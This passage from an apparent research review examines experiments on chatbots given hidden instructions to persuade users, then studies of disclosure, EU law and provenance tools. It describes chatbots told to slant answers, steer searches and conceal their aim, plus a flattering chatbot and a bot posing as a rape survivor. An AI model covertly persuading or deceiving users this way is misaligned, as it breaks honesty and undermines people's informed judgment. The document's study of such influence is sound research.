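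Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. That is less than 60% partly because some mentions of basic income did not take the assigned side. If the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations, its average effect on the people who had them because of it was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or roughly 0.07 (Velez and colleagues give 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136). The overt conversation was still about five times as effective. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two in the roughly tenfold difference between the two treatments, and something else accounts for the remaining factor of five.

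One possible explanation is that the stealth chatbot argued less. In conversations where it raised basic income, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. This is consistent with *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters across almost 19,000 conversations. The paper attributes the advantage to the amount of information AI can supply quickly. Coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. A chatbot allowed to add only a sentence or two to a conversation about something else loses most of that advantage.

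Timing also differed between the groups. People in the overt group answered the questions straight after their conversation, whereas someone in the stealth group might last have read about basic income in August. About a quarter of the people in the final survey had sent a message that offered an opening for the subject within the previous 24 hours. Among them, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations, or 0.14 after the same correction for exposure. Among those who had sent one within the previous seven days, the effect was 0.059. The comparison isn't randomised, because these groups depend on what people chose to talk about, but the pattern is what you would expect if each mention had a small effect that then wore off.

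It also means the ten-to-one ratio partly compares a fresh effect with a faded one. A survey planned for four weeks later would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but the researchers cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

### More openings, no larger effect

If too few mentions were the problem, people who received more of them should have changed their views more. To test this, the researchers reran conversations from before the trial with the hidden instruction and counted how often the chatbot would have argued its side. They didn't compare people by the number of mentions they actually saw, because those who saw many would differ from those who saw few in what they liked to discuss.

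This predicted exposure fairly well. People in the top third of predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third. But the effect was not larger for people with higher predicted exposure. It changed by −0.003 per standard deviation, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.038.

Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message did little even when users received it, but the test was too weak to settle that. The stealth group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations each and moved 0.034 standard deviations, a little under 0.03 per conversation. If every conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 further than the bottom third, which is well within the interval. The result does rule out a steep rise with exposure, but it doesn't show what twenty or fifty conversations would do, because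 hardly anyone had that many.

The stealth chatbot may also have had more chances to bring up basic income than the number of mentions suggests. The researchers' classifier counted about 18 conversations per participant during the trial in which the participant wrote something that could have led to the topic. The chatbot mentioned it in 11% of them. The classifier may have counted too many, but by this count the chatbot left most of its chances unused, as its instruction encouraged. A company could instruct its chatbot to use more of them, at a higher risk that users, or outsiders replaying conversations, would detect the persuasion.

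### When the user raises the subject

Before the main trial, the researchers used the same platform for another experiment that bears more directly on the tram question. They randomly assigned each participant's chatbot one of two hidden instructions, which applied only when social media came up. One was to argue that social media is good for mental health, omit the harms, steer web searches towards favourable sources and never reveal this slant. The other was to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot.

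Participants who used the slanted chatbot became 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media (95% interval 0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer reliable. The researchers had not preregistered this test.

The instruction was as secret as the one about basic income, but its effect was about five times as large. That is not far below the 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found for slanted writing assistants. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't make persuasion weak. The users were discussing the same topic the chatbot was instructed to sway them on, so it could slant a whole answer instead of slipping in a remark.

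The woman who asks whether her city should build a tram line is in this position. She raised the subject herself, and she wants a long answer.

How quickly this effect faded gives a rough idea of what the cancelled survey might have found. If the overt conversation about basic income had lost two-fifths of its effect in three weeks, as this one did, about 0.2 standard deviations would have remained, still several times the stealth effect. However, the effects on the two subjects may fade at different rates.

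### Did users notice?

In the final survey, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the platform "felt biased" and that they "felt like" it was trying to persuade them. The table shows the difference between each persuasive chatbot and its own control condition, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 | 0.36 |
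| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.128 | 1.55 |
| "Felt biased" | 0.120 | 1.28 |

On these figures, people in the stealth group became suspicious at least as readily as they changed their minds. The two increases in suspicion are only just statistically significant after correction for the number of questions asked.

These results don't show that noticing was four times as strong as persuasion. Opinions on basic income varied more than ratings of the chatbot, with standard deviations of roughly 1.4 and 1.0 points on the five-point scales, so a shift of the same number of points is smaller in standard deviations for opinions. In points, the shifts were 0.05 for opinions and 0.13 for the sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade, but a point of agreement that a chatbot has an agenda isn't equivalent to a point of support for paying every adult $1,500 a month. The measures also used slightly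 different comparison groups, and the intervals overlap, since the increase in perceived persuasion could be as low as 0.038 and the shift in opinion could be as high as 0.069.

Averages also don't show who became suspicious. Those people may have been the ones whose opinions changed, or they may have resisted while others changed their opinions without suspecting anything. An average rise of 0.13 points could come from one person in eight raising their rating by a point while everyone else noticed nothing unusual. In the e-book experiment, researchers could at least count how many people reported bias.

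The overt chatbot conversation moved opinions about ten times as far as the stealth instruction did, and it raised ratings of bias and persuasion about eleven and twelve times as much, respectively. Stealth therefore seems to have reduced persuasion and suspicion in nearly the same proportion, with no obvious gain in persuasion per unit of suspicion. The stealth figures are uncertain enough that the true ratios could be quite different. The two groups also rated different things, one a conversation it had just finished and the other a platform it had used for months.

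Neither question measured whether participants were aware of being influenced, since a person could agree with both statements and still believe that their own opinions were unaffected. Participants also did not have to say what the chatbot was trying to persuade them of, so someone annoyed by an unrelated answer about diets might have given the same rating as someone who had noticed the remarks about basic income.

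The more suspicious stealth group was also less willing to recommend the platform or to keep using it, by 0.113 standard deviations in each case. But its members trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages during the trial. The researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so their use is a poor guide to whether paying customers would have left.

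### From arranged conversations to everyday ones

Several writers had asked why AI's persuasive power in experiments was so hard to find elsewhere. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, suggested in September that turning this power into real influence might be harder than demonstrating it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued a week before the trial appeared that there was no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments.

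One explanation from the trial is that laboratory studies estimate the effect of a persuasive conversation once it takes place, but most people seldom have one about any particular political issue. Only 0.04% of conversations on the trial's platform concerned abortion, and 0.3% concerned immigration. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of conversations with Claude in the United States in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, which found that about 0.5% were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Multiplying a laboratory effect by the number of people who use chatbots would therefore greatly exaggerate what a hidden instruction about one issue could achieve.

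The argument is weaker for a company with broader aims. In the same analysis, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A general slant to the left or right could affect more than ten times as many conversations as a slant about elections, although it would also leave evidence in many more answers.

The laboratory studies remain the better guide for people who do raise the subject, because these people are certain to receive a message. This applies to Reddit posters who ask strangers to change their view and to anyone who asks a chatbot to help them decide. Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged, and that such people are usually harder to persuade. That may be less true of a local question on which even an engaged person has not yet taken a side.

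The researchers list reasons the effects could be smaller or larger outside the study. They studied one issue, chosen because opinions on it should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on a polarising issue or in a prominent election. Their payments and the changes to the home page probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. On the other hand, they kept the instruction deliberately mild and gave the models no special training in persuasion, which earlier work has shown can make them more effective. Participants had used the platform for only four weeks before the persuasion began, whereas many people have used their usual chatbot for years. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which could have made them more watchful.

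The last limit affects the findings on detection most. Participants had been told to expect persuasion, which is the Zurich researchers' objection to experiments with consent. The control group received the same notice, so the notice alone can't explain why the stealth group was more suspicious. But it may have made people more likely to see an odd remark about basic income as an attempt to persuade them. Users without the notice might have let the same remark pass.

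## Does disclosure help people recognise influence

Participants in the eight-week trial knew that they might meet persuasive information, but not what the chatbot would argue for. A company could tell its users much more. Before the woman with the tram question typed anything, the company could tell her that she would be talking to an AI (identity disclosure), or that it had instructed the chatbot to turn her against trams, and how (intent disclosure). It could also give a general warning that chatbots can have such instructions, without saying whether this one did. Or she might have already taken a short lesson in how language models work, usually called AI literacy training.

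Researchers have tested all of these, mostly by measuring whether opinions move less. Identity disclosure usually makes no difference to how far opinions move, while some of the others reduce the shift by a quarter to a half. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether the people whose opinions moved less had also recognised the influence.

### Telling people that it is an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message from GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label did not significantly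 change this effect, and the results rule out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points compared with no label.

Only 31% of readers who saw no author thought that an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a person had. The label was therefore news to many readers, and nearly all of them believed it, so it probably didn't fail because readers had already guessed. The label also called the AI an expert, which may have cancelled out some distrust.

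Studies of conversations have had mixed results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. GPT-4o, presented to some as an AI and to others as an "expert", then argued against that belief. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two presentations. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

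Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found a large difference with a similar method. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory. Those who thought they were talking to a human, such as a journalist or a communication student, lost about 13 points of confidence in the theory, compared with 7 for those who knew it was an AI. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less judged by a machine, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral. Part of the gap may exist because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If suspicious people are also harder to persuade, removing them from one group makes that group look easier to persuade.

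Identity disclosure may therefore matter when people would otherwise mistake a program for a person and the subject is personal to them. This was true of the Reddit users who argued with a program posing as a rape survivor, but someone who opens a chatbot app already knows they are talking to a program.

### Telling people what it is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared identity and intent disclosure in one experiment. In late July 2026, the researchers recruited 1,500 British adults and randomly assigned each person one of 60 policy proposals. Participants rated the proposal, discussed it for two to six rounds with a chatbot running GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade participants with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. They framed the conversation as outreach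 from a campaign promoting the policy, and chose proposals on which chatbots had previously been persuasive so that there would be an effect for disclosure to reduce.

The server running the chatbot never received information about which group a participant was in, so the chatbot could not adapt to it. Only the page around the chat differed:

- **Control:** participants saw no label.
- **Identity disclosure:** a card said that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. Participants had to stay on the card for at least ten seconds.
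- **Intent disclosure:** the same card also named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and said that it would not admit to persuading. The banner added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion".

| Measure | Control | Identity | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of a persuasion attempt, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
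| Share who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

(The awareness figures are the paper's estimates for someone who started with a neutral opinion.)

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test to check whether they had missed an effect of the label. Before collecting data, they decided that an effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, and the whole range of plausible effects (a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08) fell inside those limits. At the edge of that interval, the label would have removed about a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

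The label added little information, because 98% of people in the control group already knew that they had talked to an AI. In the same group, 29.5% remembered seeing a label, although they had not been shown one.

Intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with identity disclosure (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants who received it reported arguing back more in their heads, found the chatbot more manipulative and felt colder towards it, although they were not reliably angrier. They also wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so leaving early does not explain the smaller shift. About a fifth of them could not correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. If the disclosure had no effect on those people, it reduced the shift among the rest by about 8.6 points, or two-thirds.

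The card disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Participants might have resisted because they knew which way the chatbot was pushing, or because they disliked learning that it had been told to hide this. Some may also have reported less change than they felt, because people don't like to admit they were swayed.

### The persuasion knowledge account

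Rauchfleisch and Jungherr interpret their results through the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. In this model, people learn over a lifetime what persuaders want and how they work. Once people recognise a message as a persuasion attempt, its meaning changes. The woman might first read a figure about construction overruns as an answer to her question. After learning of the company's instruction, she might read it as something the company wanted her to see. She can then decide how to respond, including by arguing back or accepting the point.

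On this account, a disclosure changes people's response only if it reveals a motive they had not already recognised. An identity label such as "This is an AI" reveals no motive, which explains why labelling had no effect even in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, where many readers learned something from the label.

The account fits the direction of the results better than their size. Awareness of a persuasion attempt was 0.7 points higher on the seven-point scale in the intent group than in the identity group. But people in the control group already leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, so a modest rise in awareness accompanied a halving of persuasion. The researchers also measured awareness and counterarguing after people had given their final opinions, so someone who had resisted for another reason might have concluded afterwards that they had seen through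 the chatbot.

### General warnings and literacy lessons

If the exact instruction matters most, a general warning should work less well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. The general warning said that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that someone can "prompt" them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants discussed housing with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. In the second experiment, a third group also learned which side the model would argue for.

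In the second experiment, the general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, with no significant difference between them. But each estimate could be off by more than three points, so the specific warning might still be somewhat better. Across both experiments, warnings reduced opinion change by 48%.

That figure is less solid than its interval of 37% to 59% suggests. The researchers calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and then averaged them. When they averaged the raw differences instead, the warnings reduced change by 2.1 points, a quarter of the average 8.4-point change in the control groups. The two methods weight the topics differently. The control figure also includes some change that wasn't persuasion, because the model usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to soften anyway. Removing that drift would make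 the percentage reduction larger.

A general caution did not clearly reduce persuasion in another experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before ChatGPT tried to talk them out of that belief, some participants read that AI systems may remain biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. This reduced persuasion by about 2%, which could easily be chance. Others read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, which reduced persuasion by 23%. Adding a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party, along with details of his donations or political statements,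 brought the reduction to 28%.

Literacy training takes longer but need not mention any particular chatbot. *Train Yourself as an LLM* reports an experiment in which 274 Americans either watched a video about the history of AI or played a game in which they acted as a language model in training. Players predicted words, imitated sample answers, and chose the replies that would earn the highest reward. Everyone then interacted with an AI agent that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a cause, or recommended hotels while favouring some of them. Players had 42% lower odds of going along with the agent than people who watched the video. If half of the video group went along, about 37% of the players would. The true reduction in odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

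### Why some warnings work and others don't

These results seem to conflict with the failed warnings in the second writing experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, and with the weak effect of the "Sponsored" label on e-book shoppers. They also seem to conflict with *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some of them saw a permanent banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but it did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends.

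The table puts the disclosures side by side. The percentages are rough guides, since the studies measured different things.

| Study | What the AI did | What people learned | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | It is an AI | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a policy | Its aim and instructions | About half |
| Orchinik and Rand | Argued about politics | Such models can have motives and instructions to persuade | 46% |
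| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued about economics | AI may be biased | 2%, could be chance |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Argued about economics | Its data lean towards the other party | 23% to 28% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Recommended books | It will promote some books, and which | 17%, could be chance |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Completed people's sentences | It is biased | None detected |
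| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took the user's side | It may agree when you are wrong | None reliable |

Some of the conflict may be due to imprecise estimates. The "Sponsored" label removed about 17% of the sponsored choices that the assistant's pitch had added, but the data are consistent with a reduction of up to 44%, which is close to the effect of the successful warnings. For the flattering chatbot, the interval for the banner's effect on people's certainty that they were right includes improvements larger than 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance was worth detecting. The banner's estimated effect on certainty (0.08) was also not much smaller than its effect on how objective the chatbot seemed (0.11). The gap between perception and influence described in the paper's title may therefore be smaller than it looks.

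How specific a warning is doesn't explain the pattern well. Shoppers knew exactly which books the assistant was promoting, but the label had little effect, while Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as their specific one. The motive a warning describes seems to matter more. Orchinik and Rand's general warning described a model that someone might have instructed to manipulate people, whereas the general warning that failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment described leftover errors that designers were trying to fix. The warning given to writers may have been closer to the second, since Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. A writer who took it that way would look for false statements and find few.

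The "Sponsored" label revealed a motive, but not that the assistant would also disparage the other books. When the researchers explained the experiment afterwards, people in the labelled chat gave up their books about as often as people who had never seen a label, so they apparently still learned something new from the explanation.

The timing of warnings explains even less. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her team wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion as it comes up. Nobody seems to have tried this with writing assistants, but the "Sponsored" label and the banner about flattery were both on screen while people were using the AI, and neither clearly helped. Orchinik and Rand's warning appeared only before the conversation.

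The best remaining explanation is that a warning helps people resist an argument they can recognise as somebody else's. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew the chatbot's intent argued back more. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read the stronger message about political bias also argued back more, and they wrote more. A slanted autocomplete offers less to argue with because its suggestion continues the writer's own sentence. A flattering chatbot also offers less to argue with because it agrees with the user. A shopper who distrusts the praise for one book still has to choose another without knowing whether the criticism of that book was fair.

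This explanation comes from comparing experiments that differed in topic, model, participants and measures, so it is only a hypothesis. A proper test would use one model, one topic and one warning, and randomly assign people to debate with the AI or write with it. If the warning helped only in the debate, the form of the influence would be the likely reason.

### Less persuasion is not the same as recognition

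Suppose a slanted chatbot moves people by 10 points and an even-handed one moves them by 4, because the information it gives is useful. If a warning reduced the first figure to 5 and left the second at 4, it would have helped people recognise the slant. But the figures might instead fall to 5 and 2, which would mean people had discounted both chatbots by half. An experiment with only a slanted chatbot would show the same drop from 10 to 5 in either case, and the experiments on political conversations used only persuasive chatbots.

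DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment provides evidence that people discount good arguments. The chatbot had instructions to defend the economists' consensus and not to invent evidence. Without a message about bias, 34% of participants fully abandoned their misconception, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger message about political bias. The message did not disclose the chatbot's instruction to persuade, so participants became harder to persuade without learning why the chatbot was making its arguments.

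The literacy game offers weak but more hopeful evidence. Among people who paid, players gave more than the video group to the charity (about $72 against $63) and less to the agent that had no cause ($43 against $61), which would suggest that they had learned to tell good requests from bad ones. But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and the game affected who refused. A smaller share of players than of the video group gave in all three scenarios, including the charity one. In the hotel scenario, players rated the agent as more ethical than the video group did, even though it was favouring certain hotels, so it is very unlikely that they resisted because they had noticed the bias.

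Orchinik and Rand argue that their warning was at least partly targeted, because people's general trust in AI did not fall significantly. But someone can keep trusting AI in general and still dismiss a sound point in one conversation. Their paper leaves open whether warnings make people more discerning or merely more sceptical.

The increase in awareness that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured does not settle this either. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "My conversation partner was trying to influence my opinion on the policy." The intent group had read this on a card a few minutes earlier, so they may have agreed only because they remembered it. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the experiment can't show how often a similar card would lead people to see persuasion where there was none. The statements also didn't cover whether the chatbot had succeeded. A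 participant could agree with all of them and believe that she had resisted completely, even if her opinion had shifted by 6 points.

Researchers could separate recognition from general distrust by randomly assigning people to a slanted or an even-handed chatbot and warning a random half of each group. A general warning would work best because it would be true of both chatbots. Each chatbot would use some sound arguments and some misleading ones, and participants would rate each argument. They would then say whether the chatbot had favoured a side, which side, and how far it had changed their view.

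If the warning improved recognition, people would report bias more often with the slanted chatbot but not with the even-handed one, and would reject more of the misleading arguments while still accepting the sound ones. To test whether people were aware of being influenced, the researchers would repeat this on many topics and check whether people reported the most influence where the slanted chatbot had moved opinions most, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their word cues.

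It isn't obvious that disclosure should reduce persuasion. If the woman reads the company's instructions, listens to the chatbot anyway and decides that buses are better, the company has persuaded her openly. She could have refused to listen or looked for the other side's case. The same may be true of many people who were still persuaded in the intent group, where an effect of 6.3 points remained. Disclosing intent answers much of Carroll and colleagues' objection about consent, even if opinions move just as far.

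### What EU law requires and prohibits

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some harmful manipulation and requires chatbots to be identified as AI, but these rules would neither prohibit much of the persuasion described so far nor require companies to disclose it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The company that wants to turn people against trams could comply by showing a banner like the one that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, without disclosing that aim.

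Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider the EU's separate regulation on political advertising a better model. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsors. If an advertiser used personal data to target people, those people must be able to learn the main targeting criteria. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots. Extending the idea to them would require companies to disclose the aim and instructions behind a conversation, which helps only if the disclosure is truthful.

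Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, goes further by prohibiting AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

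A secret instruction to slant answers about trams might well count as a deceptive technique. But one voter's preference for buses is an opinion, not yet a decision, and it would be hard to show that it caused anyone significant harm. The e-book shoppers made a decision they would not otherwise have made, but at worst they ended up with a book they liked less. The rule fits better when a chatbot steers someone into a ruinous investment or away from medical treatment.

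Influence is hard to prove even in those cases. A decision that someone "would not have otherwise taken" is almost the definition of a steered change, which nobody can observe in a single person. A user's testimony may help the company, since she will say that she weighed the arguments and did the sum herself. A regulator could compare groups of users with and without the instruction, and the article covers harm to groups as well as individuals. But an attributable share of 42%, as in the tram example, would not by itself show that the instruction probably changed any particular user's mind.

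The words "aim or effect" make the regulator's task somewhat easier, because a company's written instructions can reveal its aim without anyone's testimony. The article still appears to require a link to a changed decision and to harm, and the regulator first needs a reason to ask for the instructions. The Act allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to the national authority, but a user who believes she reached her conclusion by herself is unlikely to complain.

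## Records of who contributed what, and audits from outside

The woman with the tram question won't complain to a regulator about an argument she remembers as her own. A provenance record, which shows which words or ideas came from the person and which from the AI, would let her check. But most existing tools record who produced the wording, so they can miss an argument that the AI steered the user toward and the user then wrote in their own words.

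### What HaLLMark keeps and shows

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes HaLLMark, a text editor with GPT-4 beside it. The tool keeps every prompt and reply, sorts the prompts into requests for new text and requests for edits, and puts them on a timeline with the writer's own typing. Text pasted from a reply turns orange, and a pie chart shows the AI's share of the text. If the writer rewords the pasted text, it loses its colour and counts as the writer's.

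Writers can also mark text green by hand if they feel the AI influenced it. The researchers tried to automate this by measuring overlap with the AI's replies and using OpenAI's detector for AI-written text, but the writing experts on the team found the methods too unreliable. The label most relevant to covert persuasion therefore depends on writers noticing the influence.

Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes writing one story in HaLLMark and 20 minutes writing another in a plain editor with a chatbot and a list of past prompts.

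| Average per writer | Plain editor | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| Text written by the AI | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Text the writer marked as AI-influenced | No such label | 3.0% |
| Requests for new text | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Comfort with publishing under their own name, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Usefulness for telling others about AI use, from 1 to 7 | 3.1 | 6.3 |

The writers asked for new text about as often in both editors, so the drop in AI-written text may not mean they relied on the AI less. One writer said the colouring "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine", and HaLLMark counts modified text as human. Some of the drop may be AI text that writers reworded. In the memory experiments, improving other people's ideas led participants to claim them, so a tool that rewards rewording might encourage writers to claim the AI's ideas as their own, a mistake it could otherwise help correct.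 Nobody seems to have tested this.

The writers' greater comfort with publishing is also ambiguous. One was pleased to learn that 90 or 95% of the text was their own, more than they had thought. But HaLLMark cannot detect bias in the AI's suggestions, as *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) points out, so a writer using a slanted assistant could be reassured by the same chart. Hoque and colleagues built HaLLMark to help writers keep control and follow publishers' rules. Zindulka and colleagues note that its design rationale did not draw on research about memory.

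IdeationWeb, a design tool by Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), tracks ideas instead of wording. According to Zindulka and colleagues, it shows human and AI ideas as similar nodes in a kind of mind map, in different colours. This is closer to what would help in the tram case, because a node for "compare the cost with buses" could keep the AI's colour however the woman later phrased the thought. But one colour can't describe an idea that both sides shaped. IdeationWeb was also designed to help designers develop ideas over several rounds, not to reveal a slant.

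### What readers learn from a record

Several newer tools are mainly for people who judge someone else's writing. In Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues' *DraftMarks* (2026), masking tape marks AI-written passages, and clicking eraser crumbs reveals the prompt behind them. Teachers can also see dried glue where the writer removed an AI suggestion.

The researchers gave 70 people a 600-word essay written with ChatGPT. Half saw it with these marks, and half saw the AI's sentences highlighted beside the chat log. On seven questions, mostly about how the writer and the AI had worked together, the first group averaged 4.3 correct answers and the second 2.9. Yet the second group felt almost as well informed, rating whether they had enough information about the writing process at 5.2 out of 7, compared with the first group's 5.7. Readers can evidently have the whole transcript without understanding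 it. Siddiqui and colleagues leave the possible benefits to writers for future study. One of them, Adam Coscia, told Georgia Tech that using the tool made him realise "small AI choices can subtly reshape what I'm trying to say", but that is one remark from someone who helped build it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanly*, go further and issue certificates. Their editor logs typing, pasting and any use of its built-in AI, then produces a replay and a digitally signed report, so that a reader can detect later changes to the signed parts. The woman could get an accurate certificate showing that she typed her whole letter by hand, even after an hour with a slanted chatbot in another window. The log would show that she left the editor and came back, but not what she read in between.

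*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes software that records the request behind each change to a document. The author types an instruction such as "shorten" into the document, and the AI must declare which words it added, deleted or transformed. The declaration is necessary because correcting "recieved" leaves the same text as deleting it and writing "received" afresh. The software then checks that the declared changes turn the old version into the new one, but it can't check whether the AI described their origin correctly. The larger gap for detecting covert persuasion is that the record contains the author's requests but not the company's. If a hidden instruction from the company slanted a paragraph, the record would still list the author as the person who asked for it.

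### What writers learn about themselves

In *IRIS*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 14 creative writers, and later of another 11, and let them search every stage of a draft. The writers could click on a passage to see its earlier wordings or ask where they had been stuck longest. Some found that the history challenged their beliefs about how they wrote, while others used it to confirm what they already thought. But the study was about understanding one's writing process, and no one was trying to persuade the participants.

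Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Plotania* that showing writers which contributions came from the AI made them more aware of those contributions, but also made them anxious about their identity as writers and led them to use the AI less. However, someone can know that a sentence came from an AI without knowing whether it changed her mind.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, compared what people wrote with what they said about the AI's influence. The 47 participants each did an analytical and a creative writing task about an O. Henry short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a list of points for the creative task. The researchers measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion, including texts by people who had not seen it.

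Those people's texts already scored 0.64 for similarity of meaning, against 0.68 with the suggestion, a difference that could be chance. Two texts about the same story will resemble each other anyway, so a high score alone is weak evidence of influence. Wording, structure and tone did move towards the suggestion, mainly in the analytical task. But more people reported using the suggestion in the creative task (22, against 15 in the analytical task), although about the same number had received one in each. They may have taken a direction from the list without using its words, in which case their reports revealed influence that the measurements missed.

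Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars showing how closely a draft matched the AI text the writer had consulted, and watched four students use it. One tried to make the bars "go lower", and another decided "I could rely more on it". A writer could lower the bars by rephrasing a borrowed argument without changing the argument itself.

No trial appears to have tested whether a provenance record helps people judge how far an AI has changed their opinions. The studies above measured readers' understanding, writers' comfort, awareness of the AI's contributions, or similarity between texts. A trial would need an assistant whose slant is known to change opinions. It would show a random half of the users their record, then ask all of them how much the assistant had influenced them.

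### Every word human, the argument not

Suppose the woman writes to her council with a slanted assistant, in an editor that records the origin of the text.

| What happens | What the editor records |
|---|---|
| The assistant suggests "The tram budget would pay for two hundred new buses." | Nothing, since she hasn't accepted it |
| She ignores the suggestion and writes about noise | Her words |
| Ten minutes later she types, "For the price of one line, every neighbourhood could have a bus at the door." | Her words |
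| She finishes the letter | 100% human, 0% AI |

Every entry in the record is correct, but the comparison her letter depends on came from the assistant. She used the idea from a sentence she had rejected, perhaps without realising it.

A fuller log would also keep the suggestions she turned down. Bhat and colleagues used such logs to replay each suggestion to the writers they interviewed. Her log would show that the assistant mentioned buses first, but not that she would otherwise have left them out. At the odds they found, a suggestion would raise the share of writers who typed something about a topic from, say, 20% to 29%. Even if the suggestions caused that whole increase and discouraged nobody from mentioning the topic, they would account for only about 31% of the mentions. Most writers who took up a suggested topic would have written about it anyway, and their logs would look the same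 as the logs of those who would not have.

No log lists the points the assistant never suggested. To find those, someone has to know the subject or consult another source.

### An opinion saved beforehand

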